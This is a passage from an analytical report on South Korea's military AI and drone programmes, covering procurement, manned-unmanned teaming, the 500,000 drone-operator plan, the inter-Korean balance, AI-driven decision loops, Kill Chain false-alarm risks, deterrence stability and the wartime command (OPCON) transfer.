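| Loitering precision weapon | Hanwha | Find targets in flight and launch attack drones | 2029 |
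| KF-21 fighter with an AI pilot and unmanned aircraft | Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI) | Team crewed and unmanned aircraft | After 2030 |

The dates in the table come from Choi. The government wants to take over OPCON in 2028, but the improved allied command system is not due until 2029. If both schedules hold, South Korean commanders would spend their first months in charge using the older system, which dates from 2015.

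### Data, procurement and money

South Korea's secrecy rules made the military data needed for AI hard to find, share or use. Several offices in the defense ministry shared responsibility for data, with none in charge. The leading civilian technology companies, including Naver, Kakao and Samsung, showed little interest in defense work because the market was small and they could not freely use their own intellectual property.

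Procurement also caused problems. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) buys weapons, while the ministry oversees support systems and commercial products, and AI software often doesn't fit clearly into either category. For example, research money is hard to get for a general training system, which counts as support equipment, but can be available for an AI simulator for the K2 tank, which counts as part of a weapons purchase. The services also often failed to specify what they wanted AI to do, so much more money went into developing technology than into building it into working systems. Raska had found a similar imbalance between hardware and software a decade earlier.

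The government has since tried to fix the organisational problems. The defence ministry planned a national Defense AI Center for 2024, modelled on American and British offices. Coordination was still weak at the end of 2025, when a presidential-level AI committee called for a chief AI officer for defence, which Defence Innovation 4.0 had already promised. On 2 January 2026 the ministry created a Defense Artificial Intelligence Planning Bureau and a deputy minister's post to direct its use of AI. The government hoped to pass a law on defence AI by mid-2026.

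It has also begun to relax its control over data. Choi describes plans for "data safe zones" at five sites, where companies and researchers could work with military data in a closed environment after officials removed identifying details. Digital Watch's *Defence AI Centre at heart of Korean strategy* reports a related plan to share data with defence firms, and says about 30 experts are drafting safety and reliability standards for AI weapons. These measures address the right problems, but they depend on officials releasing data that is useful for training military systems.

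Spending is harder to judge. The ministry spent around 190 billion won on AI-related technology from 2017 to 2021, and expected to spend about 100 billion in 2023 alone. For 2026, Choi gives a budget of 142.7 billion won for AI in command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving, four times the year before. That implies about 36 billion in 2025, well below the 2023 figure, so the two figures almost certainly cover different things. The fourfold rise may partly reflect what officials chose to count. Majumdar notes in *Smart forces* that South Korea has not said how much it intends to invest in defence AI overall.

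Even the 2026 figure is only about 0.2 percent of the 65.8 trillion won defence budget and 2.4 percent of defence research spending. It probably excludes spending on AI within larger weapons projects and money from civilian ministries. On the factors that Raska and Bitzinger listed, South Korea has plenty of commitment from its leaders, but its funding and supply of military AI specialists have been modest.

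### How crewed and unmanned units work together

In a MUM-T operation, a crewed unit sets the task and usually stays farther from danger. Unmanned vehicles go ahead, search, and send back sensor data. Software may sort the information and suggest a response, and a person then decides whether to send a vehicle closer, attack or withdraw.

Each service chose a unit to test this under Defence Innovation 4.0. A brigade of the army's 25th Division was to combine unmanned combat vehicles and drones with attack helicopters. The navy assigned its Fifth Fleet to mine clearance, where autonomous detectors can search a minefield while sailors stay outside it. The air force's 20th Fighter Wing was to pair fighters with unmanned aircraft, and the 1st Marine Division was to send robots to clear obstacles for its amphibious vehicles.

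Staged trials of this kind can show that the vehicles and their controls work together under planned conditions, but not how a team would perform while an enemy jams its links, lays unfamiliar mines or shoots at its operators. Choi warns that AI weapons depend heavily on networks, which makes them vulnerable to electronic attack, and that a strike on one hub could paralyse a whole command system. A more useful trial would let an opposing force try to break the connections, and would measure how well the crewed unit kept operating without its unmanned vehicles.

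A successful demonstration does not prove that manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T) saves manpower. The ministry's plan starts with remote control, which moves operators out of danger but still requires them. South Korea would save much manpower only when one person could supervise several vehicles, which requires the autonomy planned for later stages. The vehicles also need maintenance crews, which reduces any saving.

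The South Korean army plans pilot units for an advanced manned-unmanned force by 2027 and expects the main drones and robots to become practical between about 2028 and 2032, according to Particle News' *South Korean Army Weighs Battalion-Level Suicide Drones*. That schedule would put most manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T) at the experimentation stage today on Raska's scale of speculation, experimentation and implementation.

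### Fewer soldiers and more customers

The shortage of soldiers makes it difficult for South Korea to slow its turn to AI and unmanned systems. Its forces have shrunk by 20 percent in six years, to about 450,000, according to *South Korean Drone Warriors Take Flight*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA. That is below the 500,000 that Defense Reform Plan 2020 had set as the target for a smaller, better-equipped force, and much of the technology meant to make up for the missing troops is still years away.

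Korea Pro's *Artificial intelligence takes center stage in South Korea's defense strategy* (2024) likewise presents AI as a response to a shrinking and ageing population. Yoo (2026) reports that the use of AI in conflicts from Ukraine to Iran has also strengthened Seoul's wish for "sovereign" military AI, meaning systems it controls.

Exports give South Korea another reason to develop weapons that need fewer people, which suit its own army and can also appeal to foreign armies short of recruits. *South Korea as a Rising Defence Exporter* (Lee, 2025) describes how the country became one of the main suppliers of military equipment to NATO's European members after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Hanwha is developing a version of its K9 howitzer, the K9A3, that can drive itself and work with crewed vehicles. KAI hopes to add its AI pilot to both the new KF-21 and existing aircraft such as the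 FA-50.

An opinion article in The Korea Times in June 2026 argued that buyers may increasingly want battle-management software, AI command networks and teaming systems instead of individual weapons. If that is right, South Korea's strength in manufacturing will matter less. Its arms industry has grown by making tanks, guns and aircraft, and the country's best software companies have mostly stayed out of defence.

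Large equipment contracts still matter, and South Korea does not always win them. On 6 July 2026 Canada chose Germany's ThyssenKrupp Marine Systems over Hanwha Ocean as preferred supplier for 12 submarines, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2026) recorded in a set of briefs on Canadian-Korean technology cooperation. One brief treats control over the software layer of military AI as a question of sovereignty. This also affects South Korea as a buyer, because a force that relies on foreign autonomy software may have to wait for the supplier before changing how its drones behave, whereas the Ukrainian units Raska admires alter theirs in real time.

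Exports also bring in money and keep engineers employed, which supports what Raska calls defence management capacity, but they don't by themselves improve doctrine.

### Training 500,000 drone operators

In September 2025 the defence ministry announced a plan to train 500,000 "drone warriors". The plan aimed to give every soldier a chance to gain practical experience and a piloting qualification, and to bring the forces closer to the domestic drone industry (The Star, *South Korean military to boost unmanned capabilities by training 500,000 'drone warriors'*, 2025). The ministry set aside about 20.5 billion won for 2026, partly to buy small commercial training drones with locally made parts. Choi refers to "500,000 war drones", which is probably a mistranslation, since other accounts use that figure for the number of people.

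Militarnyi's *South Korea to Train 500,000 Drone Operators*, citing The Chosun Daily, put the first purchase at 11,000 drones, compared with the roughly 1,100 the military already had. That is one new drone for every 45 trainees, and about 41,000 won ($30) per trainee. Particle News later gave the year's funding as about 25 billion won, which would raise the figure to about 50,000 won per trainee. Soldiers can share training drones, and simulators could reduce the need for them, but at this level most trainees would get an introduction and little regular practice.

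The ministry plans to produce 110,000 drones for all the services by 2029, about one for every four people in today's forces, according to OODA Loop's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea*. The defence minister said drones should become a "universal combat tool" instead of equipment for a few units, and the army chief, General Kim Gyu-ha, wants soldiers to find them as easy to use as their rifles. This makes sense, because a soldier who has flown a drone should better understand how to hide from one, and conscripts take the skill with them into the reserves and civilian work.

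Min-Cheol Jung (2026), in *South Korea's 500,000 Drone Warriors Will Be a Hollow Force*, published by War on the Rocks, describes South Korea as trying to match the scale of drone use in Ukraine, but expects the resulting force to be hollow. CEPA's article argues that trained people are not necessarily capable operators and that both instructors and drones are in short supply. Yang (2026), in *South Korea's Drone Security*, argues that in a war that destroys drones in large numbers, victory increasingly depends on producing and replacing them and on keeping them in use.

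Raska has not assessed the Korean plan, but in August 2025 he discussed a similar one in Singapore, where every recruit now learns to operate and counter drones. He called such training valuable but not enough to change the outcome of a war. He wanted specialised units in which engineers and programmers work beside the operators and quickly change equipment and tactics. His main example was the Ukrainian drone force under Robert Brovdi, which he said made up less than two percent of Ukraine's forces but had caused more than a third of confirmed Russian casualties in recent months. If those figures are roughly right, a few excellent units can matter more than basic drone training for everyone.

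This paragraph applies Raska's framework to the plan, and the conclusions are not his. South Korea's conceptual path is to emulate Ukraine's mass use of cheap drones, with some adaptation to a conscript army. The technology is at the experimentation stage and would approach implementation if the 110,000 drones reached working units. The organisation has changed least, because the army intends to add drone qualifications to its existing branches rather than create a drone corps. Together these point to "modernization plus", the label Raska gave South Korea in 2016.

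South Korea's army has no separate drone corps, but it could change more if every squad fought with drones than if it kept them in a specialist branch. It is considering attack and reconnaissance drones for battalions and smaller units, and it plans to have more than 50,000 drones by 2029, enough to equip each squad. This would count as transformation in Raska's sense only if junior commanders had the authority to use the drones and revise their tactics, and the army gave up some of its older ways of fighting.

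## The military balance between the two Koreas since 2022

On 26 December 2022, five small North Korean drones crossed the border, and one entered the no-fly zone around the presidential office in Seoul. South Korea sent up jets and attack helicopters. Its forces fired about 100 rounds but brought down none of the drones, according to DW's *North Korea drones trigger political blame game in South* (2023). The military acknowledged the breach of the no-fly zone on 5 January 2023, according to Reuters' *North Korea drone entered no-fly zone near Yoon's office, South says* (2023).

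President Yoon told the armed forces to send two or three times as many drones into the North. The United Nations Command, which monitors the armistice, concluded a month later that both countries had violated it, according to 38 North's *How to Respond to the New North Korean Threat From UAVs* (2023).

Raska discussed the incident in *The Seoul Drone Scare's Message for Asia's Military Planners*, published in The Straits Times on 16 January 2023 and reprinted in The Star as *A scary message*. Much of his argument was that cheap drones let countries build military power without buying expensive aircraft. A small commercial drone cost less than $1,000 and an Iranian-made Shahed attack drone about $20,000, while an unarmed American Predator cost about $40 million. Defenders also struggled to find and hit drones that flew low over rooftops. He asked, but did not answer, whether South Korea's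 forces, or any other major army in the region, could fight while coping with thousands of drones, cyberattacks, missile strikes and intelligence "blackouts".

Four days earlier, in RSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2023), he had argued more broadly that "Nintendo armies", which fixate on high-tech weapons, "do not matter in real wars". He wrote that South Korean and American forces had concentrated on deterring a major war with advanced weapons, but that computer simulations and command-post drills could not reproduce the destruction seen in Ukraine. He wanted planners to pay more attention to leadership and the will to fight, and to prepare for crises beyond the peninsula, such as one over Taiwan.

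This is close to his 2016 complaint about hardware and software, and the drone incident supports part of it, since South Korea had costly aircraft in the air and no good way to stop a cheap drone. But the incident doesn't show anything about the will to fight, and Raska's line about Nintendo armies goes too far. In the same paper he credits Ukraine's surviving air defences, which are also advanced weapons, with denying Russia control of the air. He also cautions that the war's unusual features limit its general lessons. His warning that Russia, Iran, China and North Korea were forming a "Eurasian threat-belt" has held up well for Russia and North Korea, which were fighting on the same side within two years.

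### What each side is good at

Troop and tank counts are a poor measure of the military balance between the two Koreas because their strengths differ so much. In RSIS's *Tailored Deterrence* (2016), Raska described the North's conventional forces as large and deployed far forward, but technologically obsolete, short of supplies and poorly trained. The South has better weapons and an arms industry that now supplies NATO countries. The North compensates with nuclear weapons, missiles, massed artillery and cheaper means such as drones and cyber units.

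South Korea and the United States could probably defeat a North Korean invasion, but the North could do terrible damage to the South before losing. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, Park (2025) reported a consensus among experts that the North was unlikely to seek war because of the "vast military gap" between it and the two allies. That comparison includes American forces, so it does not show how South Korea would fare with less American help.

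In November 2026 South Korea's defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, told the National Assembly's budget committee that the South still had the advantage in conventional forces but that the North was closing the gap in science and technology (Park 2026, *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap*). A minister has an obvious incentive to stress a growing threat when addressing a budget committee, but North Korea's experience since 2024 gives his claim some support.

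### What North Korea has gained from Russia's war

North Korean troops began fighting for Russia in late 2024. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they have received extensive training in modern warfare, and Russia is transferring drone, ballistic missile and nuclear submarine propulsion technology to Pyongyang. Ukraine's General Staff said in October 2025 that North Korean drone crews were spotting targets across the border in Ukraine for rocket artillery. This may be the war's most valuable lesson for North Korea's artillery-heavy army, because a cheap drone can shorten the time between finding a target and shelling it.

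Ukraine's military intelligence chief said in 2025 that Russia had agreed to help North Korea produce Shahed-type drones. Nah (2026) warns in *Countering North Korea's Growing Drone Threat* that North Korean copies of Russian and Ukrainian drones could pose an acute threat to South Korea and Japan.

The North's troops learned some of this from practitioners adapting in real time, as Raska's 2025 commentary for RSIS would predict. North Korea has had people at the front, while Seoul, according to the Lowy Institute, has largely treated the war as a distant concern. It is much less certain whether the North's soldiers who were there can change how the rest of their army fights, since that army is at least as hierarchical as the South Korean army Raska criticised.

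AI is the least certain of the North's gains. State media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI, but outsiders could not check what the software did. The software might have been simple image recognition that guides a drone in the last few seconds of flight. North Korea is short of advanced chips and reliable electricity, and it probably has little well-labelled military data to train models on. These shortages should slow the development of an AI command network far more than that of a drone that recognises vehicles, because such a drone can use cheap commercial parts.

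South Korea has started to adapt. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *The Race for Drone Dominance on the Korean Peninsula* reports that Hanwha is mass-producing a laser that can disable low-flying drones, and that a new Drone Operations Command connects reconnaissance drones to K2 tanks so the tanks can aim at what the drones find. Seoul has also dropped a plan to buy more Apache attack helicopters because drones could hit them too easily. The laser addresses the cost problem of 2022 because each shot is cheap, but it must still detect the drone first.

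### Raska's "Super-OODA loop"

Better sensors and faster software could also change how a war begins. Raska addresses this in *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?*, a January 2025 commentary that does not mention Korea.

The OODA loop is John Boyd's model of how decisions are made in combat. Boyd was an American fighter pilot. In his model, a pilot observes, orients himself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. The pilot who completes these steps faster forces the other to react. Raska says AI already helps people with each step. He expects "Super-OODA loops" within two decades, in which machines take most of the steps themselves, faster than people can follow. In his example, a machine intercepts a hypersonic missile under rules set in advance, without the usual human oversight. He also warns that an enemy could use decoys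 or false data to cause "miscalculations or misfires".

He developed the warning that April in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), written for an international commission on military AI. Following Boyd, he treats orientation as the most important step because it draws on experience, culture and the ability to rethink a problem. If software does this work, commanders may act quickly on an interpretation they cannot check. Raska calls the resulting confusion a "digital fog of war". He also argues that faster decisions leave less time to reflect and control escalation, and that false data could trigger unintended escalation.

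Raska admits that the fully AI-driven loop is still "largely academic and theoretical". The only material on Korea in the April paper is about pilots in the Korean War.

### Applying the loop to the Kill Chain

This example is an inference from Raska's general argument, applied to a pre-emptive strike under Kill Chain. Suppose a drone films a mobile launcher leaving a tunnel. Software identifies the vehicle, compares its movements with past launches and estimates whether the launcher is preparing to fire. The software then suggests a weapon, and a commander approves the strike or waits.

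AI can help a great deal with finding and identifying the launcher, but much less with judging whether the crew is rehearsing, bluffing or about to attack, and the decision depends on that judgement. Raska saw this difficulty before AI was part of the discussion, writing in his 2016 commentary that the allies' key challenge would be to recognise the signs of an impending attack in real time, particularly as the North moved towards nuclear-armed missiles on mobile launchers.

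Even very accurate software could raise mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. If launchers left their shelters 1,000 times, and only one of those movements was preparation for an attack, a program that always caught the real case and wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the others would raise about 11 alarms, ten of them false. The numbers are invented, but the problem exists with any rare event. Training data can do little to fix it, since no one has ever recorded the preparations for a North Korean nuclear attack.

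The consequences of a false alarm also differ greatly across the three-axis system. The middle column below comes from Choi's March 2026 brief, and the last column is an inference.

| Part of the system | What planners want AI to do | Possible result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Kill Chain | Identify and track targets, shorten strike decisions | An unprovoked attack on a nuclear-armed state |
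| Missile defence | Predict flight paths, assign interceptors, filter out false alarms | Wasted interceptors |
| Massive retaliation | Manage target lists, assess damage | A large strike out of proportion to what happened |

Raska's example of a hypersonic missile belongs in the second row, where a machine has to act quickly and a mistake is usually tolerable. The case for automating pre-emption is far weaker. Commanders would best use the time saved on finding the launcher to check the evidence, but planners want to shorten the decision itself.

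### Does AI make deterrence less stable?

Choi thinks military AI could lead to escalation in several ways. Unreliable predictions could cause a government to escalate by mistake. Quick decisions could start the fighting sooner and leave less time for the two governments to communicate. Because AI weapons depend on networks, South Korea or the United States might also mistake a limited attack on one part of a network for the start of a campaign to disable their forces, and respond too strongly.

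Her most serious concern is Pyongyang's reaction. If North Korean leaders come to believe that the South could find and destroy their nuclear weapons, they may use them early in a crisis, before they lose them. This danger exists even if the AI works, and it could grow as the AI improves or simply as South Korean officials advertise it.

The opposite view appears in *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026), a report on a workshop that RSIS held in February 2026. It summarises the discussion as noting that AI can strengthen armed forces "without necessarily destabilising deterrence". This is thin evidence about Korea, because the statement concerns the Indo-Pacific as a whole and the report contains little argument for it. The closest is a suggestion by a discussant, Daniel Balazs, that Chinese strategists might see their own military AI as stabilising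 because it keeps the United States from becoming too dominant. Two other speakers said that China's advances were raising confidence in Beijing and fear among its rivals, which is a reason for concern. Raska was not listed as a participant.

Balazs's suggestion that AI could stabilize deterrence by helping the weaker side keep up also applies poorly to South Korea. North Korea is the weaker side, so by this reasoning its use of AI would be stabilizing, whereas South Korean AI that exposes the North's launchers would widen the gap.

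Choi's account is more specific and more convincing, though no crisis has tested it. The incentive to fire early also predates AI, because the allies have reportedly had options for pre-emptive strikes since 2013. The North can also respond by making its weapons harder to find. In October 2026 it announced a test of two types of submarine-launched cruise missile. Weapons that could survive a first strike would reduce the pressure to use them early and make Kill Chain less effective.

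AI could also calm some situations. Choi suggests that automated monitoring of the DMZ could reduce false alerts and show, without intrusive inspections, whether both sides were keeping to an agreement. She recommends shared AI safeguards with the United States and, as far as possible, crisis communication with Pyongyang.

The more immediate danger may be smaller clashes. In 2022, Yoon's order turned an incursion by five North Korean drones into an exchange across the DMZ, and AI was not needed for that escalation. Raska noted in 2016 that the allies' plan for responding to such provocations relied heavily on outside powers, such as Russia and China, to control escalation. This weakness has probably become worse now that Russia is North Korea's partner in a war.

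### Wartime command in late 2026

South Korea wants wartime operational control (OPCON) of its forces by 2028 or sooner. General Xavier Brunson, who commands US forces in Korea, has suggested the first quarter of 2029. The difference in dates is small, but it reflects a dispute about what South Korea must be able to do before the transfer.

The three conditions for OPCON transfer that the allies agreed on in 2015 are still the basic framework, Bahk (2026) reported in *Korea seeks to complete key OPCON verification, set transfer year by Dec*. South Korea must be able to lead the combined defence, the allies must be able to counter the North's nuclear and missile threats, and the security situation must be suitable. The allies are checking the planned Korean-led command in three stages. They carried out an assessment for the second stage during their 2026 summer exercise but had set no target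 year for the transfer by 30 October, Bahk (2026) reported in *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks*.

Kang had hoped to finish that stage and agree on a year by the end of 2026. This now looks difficult because the annual defence talks have slipped from October to early 2027 (Bahk, 2026, *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*). Kang and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, planned to meet in Washington in December.

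Brunson said on 14 October that the allies had "new standards" to uphold because conditions had changed, citing the North's missile launches. A South Korean ministry spokesperson replied that the OPCON transfer would never happen if the requirements kept changing, though she called this her personal opinion. *Seoul pushes back against US signal for OPCON transfer delay* (Bahk, 2026) says American officials had reportedly questioned whether some requirements South Korea met in 2025 were still enough. A week later, a senior US official said the requirements had not changed but the threat was evolving faster than ever, according to The Korea Times' *US cites evolving 'threat environment' amid debate over OPCON transition* (2026).

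If the allies keep the standard set in 2015, they could approve a command prepared for an outdated threat, but if they raise it with every North Korean advance, they could delay the transfer indefinitely. Shin Beom-chul, a former vice defence minister, told Bahk that the 2015 agreement allows for changes in the security environment. He thought the North's better missiles and drones probably explained Brunson's warning, and he doubted that South Korea was expanding its surveillance and reconnaissance quickly enough. The allies gave much the same reason for postponing the transfer in 2010.

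AI could help South Korean analysts get more from their existing sensors, but it cannot make up for the satellites and aircraft that Seoul lacks. The 2029 target for the upgraded allied command system fits Brunson's date better than Seoul's.

The command structure may also change. *Korea, US float 'parallel' combined command structure after OPCON transition* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that officials were considering two independent commands instead of a single one under a South Korean general with an American deputy. Formal talks had not begun by 2 December. Separate commands would give Seoul more freedom, but they could make the warning problem harder. If American and South Korean software gave conflicting assessments of a launcher, two headquarters would have to resolve the conflict within minutes. Shared safeguards like those Choi proposes would then be more necessary and probably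 harder to negotiate.

### Is it an arms race?

Much of South Korea's build-up has causes other than competition with the North. Two of the three pressures Choi names behind its military AI, the OPCON transfer and the shrinking population, would remain if the North stopped improving its weapons. At the RSIS workshop, Brian Waidelich of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, described similar demographic pressures and doubts about the American alliance in South Korea and Japan. Seoul also wants export sales. In 2023 Raska advised preparing for wars elsewhere in the region, which also implies forces designed for more than one enemy.

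The argument works best for unmanned vehicles and software that save manpower. It works badly for Kill Chain and missile defence, which South Korea built to counter North Korean missiles, and for the new laser. In these areas the two sides respond to each other, although they buy different things. South Korea improves its ability to find launchers, and North Korea makes its missiles more mobile or deploys them at sea. Brunson's new standards add to the pressure, because each North Korean advance can now raise the level South Korea must reach before it takes wartime command of its own forces.
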